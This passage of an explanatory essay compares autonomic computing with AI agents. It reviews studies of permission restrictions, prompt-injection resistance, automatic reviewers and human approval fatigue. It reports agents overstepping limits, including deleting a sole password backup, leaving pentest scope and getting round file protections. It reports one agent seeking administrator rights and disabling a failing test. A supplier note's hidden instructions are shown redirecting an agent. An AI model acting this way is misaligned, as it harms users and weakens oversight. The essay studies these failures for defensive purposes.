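| Restriction | Test | Completed without it | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four gates | Airline service, GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Four gates | Airline service, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| FORGE, business rules | Airline service, average of three models | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, business rules | Retail service, average of three models | 86.3% | 87.4% |
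| FORGE, rule on sources of influence | AgentDojo, no attack under way | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Stricter information-flow rule | AgentDojo, no attack under way | 83.7% | 33.2% |

In customer service, the restrictions did no harm and even helped. An agent that breaks the airline's rules fails the task anyway, so blocking the mistake gives it another chance. Reddy and colleagues found almost exactly the same gain for GPT-4o mini in a second, larger set of runs, but they did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment, so that gain is less certain. Gates also add little where tools already refuse forbidden requests.

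AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks that also measures resistance to prompt injection. In its tests, FORGE cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The stricter rule, which limits where information may flow, gave similar protection but made the agent fail about three fifths of them. A likely reason for FORGE's losses is that it treats each new output of the model as depending on everything the model has read so far, so one untrusted page can taint all the agent's later work. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that unnecessary dependencies of this kind can lead to more blocking.

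FORGE's formal guarantee also holds only if every relevant action passes through the checker and the recorded facts are accurate. A call to a tool named `send_email` is easy to intercept. It is harder to intercept a program that the agent has just written and that opens its own connection to a mail server, so something has to catch it where the computer connects to the network. The guarantee covers only what the policy forbids. If the policy permits something dangerous, FORGE will permit it too, and Palumbo and colleagues leave the correctness of the policy to its author. Autonomic computing's first lesson is to check goals before they take effect, and FORGE doesn't make that any easier.

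### Permission for one task

A policy applies to everything the agent does, so it tends to be too broad for any particular task. An owner who lets the agent spend up to $500 but asks it to pay $100 has not agreed to a $499 payment. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses permission for a single task. OAuth, the standard websites use to ask whether an app may use someone's account, grants whole types of action, such as making transfers, without fixing the amount or the recipient.

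They argue that more detailed permissions don't solve this. Each extra argument multiplies the number of permissions, amounts vary continuously, and some values aren't known until the agent is working. Given the request "if the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account", nobody knows how much to pay until Citi reports the balance. The same difficulty defeats lists of allowed commands, and it arises here with only a handful of tools.

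Their system, PAuth, makes a new list for each request:

1. The user signs the text of the request, and each service involved receives a copy.
2. A language model at each service translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts from this program the exact call that the service should expect. For Chase, this is a transfer to the Citi card of a quarter of the balance, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
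3. When Citi reports a balance of $1,200, it attaches a digital signature, so that the agent cannot alter the number on the way.
4. Chase checks the agent's call against the one it expects. A transfer of $300 to the Citi card goes through. A transfer of $301, or of $300 to somebody else, makes Chase ask the user.

The agent can do anything in between, because the security doesn't depend on its good behaviour. No permission remains when the task is finished.

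To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, a set of 100 tasks and 634 adversarial calls, largely adapted from AgentDojo. The adversarial calls change an amount or a recipient, use a tool that the task does not need, or skip a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 by asking the user about each one. When the task descriptions stated every detail, all 100 tasks went through without a question to the user. With the original wording, 71 did. PAuth asked the user about the other 29, whose descriptions left out details or referred the agent to a file. One, for example, asked the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels".

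This restriction therefore causes interruptions, and how many depends on how people phrase requests. The perfect scores also deserve some suspicion, because the researchers wrote the complete descriptions and the adversarial calls themselves, and they describe the tasks as favourable. A related checker in *ToolGuardian* (2026) classified all 20 scenarios correctly, but so did a simpler program and a language model with the full rules, so the test can't show which method is better. Those scenarios were also designed together with the rules. The checker in *ActGov* (2026) also starts from the minimum tool permissions for a task, then examines each call in context. A language model only labels facts, such as where an argument came from, and fixed rules make the decision.

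PAuth also assumes that the user reads each request carefully before signing it. Reading the request is less work than checking every call, since 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. But the Friday request to keep the site fast specifies no action or amount, so the services would have little to check calls against.

PAuth treats any value that a language model composes during a task as unpredictable, and asks the user whenever a call contains one. A programming agent with a command line composes nearly everything it runs, so PAuth would go back to asking about almost every step.

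*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a programming agent's permissions, even though nobody can test all its actions. It checks the instruction files that come with a software project, where an attacker may hide harmful requests. For example, a developer wants to rename a function, but the project's file contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside computer first. Aletheia lists the permissions requested in the file. It then has the agent do the task in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, once with all the permissions and once more for each permission with only that one removed. If the renamed function still passes its tests when the agent cannot connect to the outside computer, the task did not need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file.

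The method flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average of 44 seconds and $0.22 per file. It works because a list of permissions is short even when the possible commands are endless. But it needs a task with clear tests, and it does not show that the agent will use a necessary permission well. For example, an agent that must be able to edit a shop's code to rename a function can use the same permission to break the checkout page.

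The shop's owner could apply the same idea by hand. She could give the agent a cloud account capped at ten servers, access to a copy of the site's code and no access to her email. The agent could still write whatever commands it liked, but she would again have limited the worst case in advance. Without email, it could no longer ask for the discount, and somebody would have to review the new code before it went live.

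## What changes when the goal is an ordinary request instead of a written policy?

Limits on an agent's tools and accounts cap the damage it can do, but the agent still has to work out what the operator wants. An autonomic manager gets this from its policy. An operator can give either system the wrong goal, but the effects are easier to work out for the manager because they can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

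### A mistyped price

Suppose the shop's administrator writes a utility policy with three numbers. A fast site is worth $100 an hour, each server costs $5 an hour, and text-only pages cost $20 an hour because customers like them less. The manager scores every configuration the same way:

score = 100 if pages load fast − 5 × number of servers − 20 if pages are text-only

At noon on Saturday, the site needs eight servers to load full pages fast, or five to load text-only pages fast. A fast site earns 100 points, each server subtracts 5, and text-only pages subtract another 20. Eight servers with full pages score 100 − 40 = 60, and five servers with text-only pages score 100 − 25 − 20 = 55. A single overloaded server leaves the site slow, so it earns nothing and scores −5. The manager runs eight servers with full pages because that option scores highest.

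Now suppose the administrator types $50 for the price of a server instead of $5.

| Configuration | Score at $5 per server | Score at $50 per server |
|---|---|---|
| Eight servers, full pages | 60 | −300 |
| Five servers, text-only pages | 55 | −170 |
| One overloaded server | −5 | −50 |

The manager picks the highest score, −50, and lets the site fail on its busiest day. It hasn't malfunctioned, because at $50 a server, keeping the site running would lose more money than letting it fail.

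The damage depends on the size of the error. Below about $6.67, the manager keeps the full pages. Between $6.67 and $20 it switches to text-only pages, and above $20 it gives up on the site. Typing $15 would cost the shop $5 an hour (the difference between 60 and 55 at the true price), while typing $50 would cost it $65 an hour.

The wrong price stays in force until somebody corrects it, and the error may not show at first. On a quiet Tuesday, one server can handle full pages, so the best configuration is the same at either price and the site runs normally. The shop discovers the error on Saturday, when traffic is heavier and the two prices lead to different configurations.

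But the mistake is in one line of the policy, where any reader can see that $50 is wrong, and anyone who doubts the manager's choice can redo the sum by hand. Kephart and Chess warned in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that such errors would be hard to trace, but they had in mind large systems in which many managers negotiate with one another.

"The Vision of Autonomic Computing" says that anyone who builds autonomic systems must make sure that people can specify goals correctly and that the systems behave reasonably even when people don't.

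Because goals must be correct, Kephart and Chess wanted simpler ways for people to express them. Even "maximize utility", which sounds simple, requires a person to write a complicated function that weighs many things against each other. They thought psychologists would have to help find a balance between overwhelming people with questions and giving them too few options. The shop's policy has this problem on a small scale, since few owners know whether a fast site is worth $100 an hour to them.

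Kephart and Chess proposed extra validation of goals to keep the system's behaviour reasonable. For the shop, a validation program could compare the typed price with last month's bill. It could also run the new policy on last Saturday's traffic and show the administrator that the policy would have chosen one overloaded server. In some cases, such as a shortage of resources, Kephart and Chess wanted the system to describe the problem to the operator and offer alternatives, which is close to asking a question.

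### A limit that nobody wrote down

The owner's request to the agent, "keep the site fast this weekend without spending too much", contains no price that she could mistype, but it also sets no specific spending limit. At $5 an hour each, eight servers running for 48 hours cost $1,920. If "too much" means more than $500, she can afford 100 server-hours, which is about two servers all weekend or eight servers for half a day. An agent that assumes a $500 limit will run the site very differently from one that assumes $2,000, even though both are following her request.

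So the agent chooses the number, and the owner may never see it. If the weekend goes badly, she has no policy line to correct, as the administrator did, and her request contained no error. The agent assumed the wrong number, may not have written it down, and could assume a different one next weekend.

Anthropic describes a similar gap in a post about how it builds agents. A user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap or the other rules, so it might pause and ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy. Anthropic distinguishes gaps like this, which an agent can often fill by looking something up, from questions of preference that only the user can settle. In the shop, the agent can find the price of a server on a web page, but the most the owner is willing to spend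 is a preference, although her old bills would hint at it.

### Guessing the target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when a request leaves something out. They built 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert, and based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. Within a family, the computer, the tools and the correct action stay the same. Only the wording of the request changes, in three ways:

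- how clearly it states the action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the target (four levels)
- whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared, live one (two levels)

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family and 2,208 requests in all. The agents worked in sealed containers without permission prompts. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run, then checked the differences against a list of what the agent should have changed and left alone. The researchers tested five combinations of a model and the software around it, using Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenCode, which can run models from several companies.

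The abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs crossed a boundary, meaning that the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Those percentages count only the runs in which the agent acted. Of all runs, 27 to 46 percent crossed a boundary, and in 16 to 37 percent the agent did the right thing and nothing more.

Unclear targets caused the most errors. When the request named its target exactly, 67.9 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6 percent of those runs were fully correct, and in 75.1 percent the agent acted on a wrong object. Vague wording of the action mattered less, because an agent can often work out what to do when the target is clear.

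The 8.6 percent is low partly by design, since nobody could reliably pick the right object when several fit. The agents should not have acted on the vaguest targets, but they did in about 60 percent of those runs, compared with 71 percent when the target was exact.

The agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would be dangerous. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the request concerned a contained system, and in 64.0 percent when it concerned a shared one where a mistake would spread and could not be undone. A careful administrator would slow down in the second situation. Ji and colleagues cite the case of PocketOS, a company whose agent reportedly deleted its live database and backups in 2026 while working on a test version of its system.

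The owner's request falls into the worst category Ji and colleagues tested. On most kinds of task, the agents did more than necessary in at most 38 percent of runs. That rose to 59.8 percent on tasks involving deployment and visitor traffic, and to 77.2 percent on those involving infrastructure and capacity, though Ji and colleagues treat the last figure as a trend because it comes from few tasks. They attribute the higher rates to shared controls. A change to the settings that route traffic affects every visitor, whereas deleting the wrong file affects only that file.

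Most of the models were small, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and the results describe agents running without any approval. Ji and colleagues also allowed only one correct action per task, so some defensible choices may count as mistakes.

The problem persists in stronger models, at least for unstated limits. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in four agent programs on 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting folder permissions. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Running every combination three times gave 20,160 runs.

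When the goal was unclear, the agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often, partly because some stopped to ask and nobody answered. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. An operator will notice unfinished work but can easily mistake finished work that broke a rule for success, especially if they forgot to mention the rule.

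The researchers sometimes removed a rule from the request but still held the agents to it, so the 73 points show how heavily good behaviour depended on somebody writing the rule down, rather than disobedience. In one task, the complete request prohibits access to protected material, and another version leaves that rule out. A human assistant given the shorter version might well look at the material too. Agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, so "without spending too much" is probably better than not mentioning money.

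### Doing more than the request

An agent can also identify the right target and then do things nobody asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on harmless tasks that an agent could complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that contains the only copy of the passwords for the live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have passed this run.

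The full benchmark has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four agent products and six models. Each scenario has traps, which are actions outside the user's permission that a program can detect, such as deleting the password file. The benchmark includes a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent triggered more of its traps than a scripted cautious agent did.

In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, the researchers ran each task with and without a paragraph that stated what the user consented to. Everything else stayed identical. The table shows how often the agent in Claude Code sprang at least one trap:

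| Model in Claude Code | Consent stated | Consent statement removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues treat this mainly as a problem for test designers, because a test no longer measures whether the agent can infer the boundary if the request spells it out. For an operator, the same result is encouraging, since one paragraph prevented most of the overreach.

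How much a typical operator would gain is less clear. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked. When the researchers also varied the style of the request, the number of distracting files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. MiniMax's result in the smaller set was also unstable, falling from 21.1 to 6.6 percent with a different random seed. The detection program also overcounts a little. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the program had flagged were not overreach, and all of these false positives came from one type of scenario.

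The software around the model affected overreach more than the model did. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as designed to ask before continuing.

Counting overreach also requires deciding what the user permitted. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of privacy-sensitive tasks such as "check my balance", separates what the user's words literally require from what the user would want. It counts anything beyond the literal requirement as excess, but does not claim that the user would always mind. If the shop's agent shrinks the product photos to make pages load faster, a strict test might count that as overreach, though the owner might be either delighted or furious.

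Tests built from real sessions suggest that overeagerness is milder. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public recordings of people working with coding agents, cut each one partway through, and had a language model play the user from there. The model steered the conversation towards a temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file. The three models tested averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on an overeagerness scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten continuations received the lowest score. Since every conversation was steered towards a temptation, the averages would probably be lower in ordinary work, though rare cases can do the most harm.

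In one scenario, the user only asks questions, such as "why is this slow?" Kimi K3 treated these as instructions to change something about twice as often as the model with the next-highest rate. An autonomic manager cannot make this mistake, because a policy contains no questions. In an ordinary conversation, the agent has to infer whether the user wants anything done at all.

Lim and Neo also added a written ban on getting round file protections to the project's standing instructions. Two of the three models then stopped doing it entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) also found differences between models. It gave agents 30 tasks in penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses. The agents could reach the objective only by going outside the scope written in their instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 kept to the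 scope 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it was the more capable attacker when no scope applied. Writing a limit down therefore helps a good deal, but how much it helps depends on the model.

### Can the agent notice and ask?

The comparison so far is a bit unfair to the agent. The manager that read $50 as the price of a server could not have detected a typing error unless a programmer had anticipated one. An agent could look up the cloud company's price list, or stop on concluding that a shop should let its website fail on the busiest day of the year. Kephart and Chess did not say how a program would learn what behaviour is acceptable, but a language model has at least been trained on a great deal of text about shops, prices and what people find acceptable. The agent may well do better than the manager at meeting the demand that systems behave reasonably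 when the goal is wrong.

None of the studies above tests this directly, because their requests are vague rather than wrong. The nearest evidence concerns goals the agent cannot reach. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and then introduced obstacles, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents gathered enough evidence to realise this in 98.6 percent of runs, but in about a third of the runs they carried on until they had used all 80 permitted steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had all the evidence by the fifth step, but went on to seek administrator rights and disable the failing test. An agent may likewise notice that a goal is absurd and still pursue it.

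Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent, and unsafe requests, such as attempts to guess a password, became rarer. One small model hardly ever used the tool, so its behavior barely changed. But most of the models had tended to keep going partly because the software offered no acceptable way to stop.

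Agents do ask questions in practice. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches, at 35 percent of stops, and another 11 percent of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic trains Claude to do this by putting it in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming.

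Anthropic warns against reading too much into this, because Claude may not stop at the right moments, some of its questions may be unnecessary, and product features may affect how often it asks. In 32 percent of interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections. Claude probably should have asked a question first in at least some of these cases.

Complexity is also a poor guide to when an agent needs to ask a question. "Keep the site fast without spending too much" is a simple request, but it is risky because it sets no spending limit and affects a live website. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not reliably when the danger grew or the action became vaguer. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 42.0 percent of runs on contained systems and 47.1 percent on shared ones. As the wording of the action got vaguer,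 its rate rose to 63.1 percent, then fell to 49.6 percent at the vaguest level. Their explanation is that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask, such as which of three branches to delete. Danger doesn't point to a missing fact, and a very vague request gives the agent no obvious place to start.

Asking questions does little to help agents respect unstated limits. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if somebody had answered every question the agents asked. They replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's results on the complete version of the task. On this estimate, the answers would have let the agents finish much of the work they had left unfinished, but most of the broken constraints would still have been broken. An agent that doesn't know about a rule has no reason to ask about it, and the missing rule doesn't stop it from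 finishing, which would explain the difference.

How often agents ask varies widely between models. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45 percent of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7 percent. The software running the model also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's own program and 10.5 percent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's program makes asking an obvious option, but they did not test this.

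Agents should not simply ask more questions, because questions take up the operator's time. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined questions that agents put to a simulated user before starting a programming task. Beyond a certain number, extra questions often failed to improve the results or made them worse, because they added irrelevant information. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that a user could answer matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

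Finding those few questions is hard. *CONTRA* (2026) compared several methods for coding agents and found that methods that let the model decide when to ask often miss necessary questions. Another method has the model write several programs from the same request and asks about differences in how they behave, but many of these questions are unnecessary. *CLEAT* (2026) found that two methods can ask equally often and still differ a lot in how well they judge when a question is needed. Its own training method raised the rate of asking about vague instructions to about 86 percent and the rate of judging correctly whether to ask to 84 percent. So agents can learn to ask better questions, at least on a test with prepared instructions. Kephart and Chess left this balance between too many questions and too few options to psychologists.

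The agent also needs someone available to answer its questions. If a question about spending first comes up on Saturday afternoon, while the owner is at a wedding, the agent can wait and leave the site slow, or it can guess. On Friday, while she was still at her keyboard, she could have asked it to write down what it took "fast" and "too much" to mean before it started. If it answered that it would aim for pages to load within two seconds and spend up to $2,000, she could have cut the limit to $500, then might have reconsidered on learning that this would pay for only two servers all weekend. She would then have had a small policy with numbers she could easily check. But nothing would force the agent to follow it unless she also set the spending limit in her cloud account.

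## Does approving each action keep a person in control?

A permission prompt seems like a simple way to keep the agent within the owner's $500. If she has to approve each command before it runs, the agent can't start another server without her knowledge, and nobody has to write a policy or guess what "too much" means.

The fourth lesson of autonomic computing was not to depend on operators constantly watching the system. Barrett and colleagues warned that operators who trust a system grow complacent, and that their workload falls in calm periods and jumps in a crisis.

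Asking for approval before each action seems to avoid these problems. The owner doesn't have to look for trouble, because the software brings each decision to her. Bainbridge called it impossible for a person to check a computer's decisions as they happen, but an agent that stops at every step can't act before the owner approves.

The number of prompts makes it hard to stay in control by approving each action. An agent that tunes a website over a weekend might run a hundred commands, most of them harmless, such as listing files or reading a log. After forty harmless requests in a row, the owner is likely to approve the next without thinking about it, much as Bainbridge's operators wrote down readings without taking them in. She is monitoring again, and she has a reason to click quickly because the agent can't proceed until she does. Her focus has probably changed too, since according to *Are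 You Sure?* (2026), a person who hands a task to an agent shifts from asking whether the work is safe to asking whether it is done.

An approval prompt also shows the user a command, but she needs to know its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Because people only report damage that happened, the reports can't show how often a prompt prevented it.

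Anthropic says that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people read the prompts, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97 percent if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless. To test that, someone has to plant a harmful request and see whether people reject it.

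### One dangerous command

Anthropic did so before it made its automatic reviewer, which replaces most prompts, the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own commentary, so that commentary cannot lead it to approve an action. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one stopped. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent.

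For the comparison with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding job in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

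The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 percent. Anthropic also reports how many each side caught alone, and subtraction gives the rest:

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
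| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. That is 0.6 of a percentage point more than the reviewer would have stopped alone, and 76 points more than the person would have.

The person adds so little partly because the testers did worse on the commands that the software reviewer missed. They caught only 5 percent of those, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer also caught.

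The reviewer could instead refer suspicious actions to the user for a final decision. On these figures that would work very badly, because the testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer would have stopped. A rare prompt that carried a warning would presumably get more attention than the ones in the study, but Anthropic did not test this. Claude Code combines the two arrangements. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval, so people resume approving actions in the sessions that appear riskiest.

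Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue with AI agents, the tendency to stop reading requests after too many of them. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the overall result, since testers who had seen few prompts still failed to reject about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Cutting the number of prompts would not by itself make these testers good at catching them.

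### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to justify a change that lets customers run agents for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas the shop's owner would presumably look more closely at a command that deletes her customer records. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands.

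The planted commands may also have favoured the software. The reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for, and a planted command may be unrelated to the task. When an agent oversteps by itself, the action usually looks like part of the job. Anthropic found that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of overreach. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it missed a much larger share in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests.

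Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic reviewer in real use. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged in May and June 2026, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic reviewer.

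These users chose their own mode, however, and their choice may depend on the work. Anthropic's own customer stories suggest that it does. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses the reviewer for most things but checks every tool call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, goes back to manual approval before the agent's comments reach other teams. If many people do the same, the manual sessions contain the riskiest work, and they would contain more serious harm even if manual approval prevented harm just as well as the reviewer.

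Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. When it first described the reviewer, it wrote that using it was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. This advice is hard to reconcile with testers catching 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, unless the careful person is very different from the testers. She may be, since an engineer who reads ten commands against a system she knows well is doing a different job from a tester on his sixtieth prompt in somebody else's code. But the study did not include anyone like her, so the advice is based on judgement.

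Some evidence suggests that high stakes alone do not make people careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers, for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

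Developers who said they reviewed an agent's code carefully didn't necessarily check its actions carefully. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the rest. That difference is too small to count as reliable. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 percent) than those who knew of none (43 percent). This association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review.

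The survey relies on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but its findings on workload fit Barrett and colleagues' account. About 83 percent of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload, while 63 percent rated at least half of the ten listed supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### What the prompt contains

The strongest evidence that approval can work better than it did for Anthropic's testers comes from changing what people see. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In two thirds of the unsafe requests, the violation was not visible in the action itself. For example, a user might ask an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's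 note then lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
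| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last display, the invoice request came with a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteers still had to compare this with the instruction themselves.

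Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals. The volunteers made only 12 decisions each, so they had little time to get tired. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The difference between the last two rows, which is the gain from arranging the facts, may be due to chance. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they did not register it in advance.

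The best display also takes longer to use. At the median speeds, a hundred prompts take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short description. Few people would spend an hour on approvals for a job they had delegated to save effort, and even with the best display, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. A clearer display can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they reviewed long records of an agent's actions. An interface designed to help them made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

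Volunteers who saw only a short description caught 45 percent of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two groups reviewed different actions, so the comparison is loose, but a likely reason for the gap is how often unsafe actions appeared. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so the volunteers soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to real work and to the dull control rooms that Bainbridge described. Studies that include many unsafe actions in a short session probably make people look more alert than they would be at work.

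People can still supervise usefully when they can react easily. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or defaults that favour the seller. Supervising an agent made participants less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks. Participants often avoided the manipulation without recognising it, by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. But they followed the agent's path so closely that they noticed less of the rest of the page.

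### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of requests to approve a single action. Autonomic computing similarly moved the administrator's attention from individual settings to policies, and the figures suggest that people engage more at this higher level.

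The higher rejection rate for plans than for commands is weak evidence that people catch more danger when reviewing plans. A user who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach, and asking for a different one takes little effort before work begins. Plans probably also need changing more often, since they contain many choices, unlike a command to list files. If 39 percent of plans and 3 percent of commands needed changing, both rejection rates would be exactly right, and the difference between them would not be evidence that people pay more attention to plans. People who ask for a plan have presumably also decided to read it.

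The prompts also differ in how informative they are. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans are among the most informative things an agent presents for approval, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, is the least informative. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that this difference alone could account for part of the gap. Separating the explanations would require planting the same flaw in a plan and in a command and counting how often people noticed it, but Anthropic planted only commands.

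Approving a plan also has a weakness, because the person can't take account of what the agent reads afterwards. In the invoice example, the plan to reconcile the invoices and send the totals was fine, but the supplier's note later changed what the agent did. A good plan review can still catch a misunderstanding of the request, which is the most common reason the developers in Wu and colleagues' study gave for intervening.

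A plan also covers one task, whereas a policy stands until somebody changes it. Yan (2026) tested standing policies in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on actions that an automatic reviewer referred to them, including all seven excessive ones. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

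| Method | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automatic reviewer refers actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The person's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The rules gave the weakest protection. The difference from the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second did not. The second group's result also suggests that having software refer suspicious actions to a person may not stop them. The reviewer referred every excessive action, but people approved 46 percent of them. The prompts included no warning, so a referral looked like any other request.

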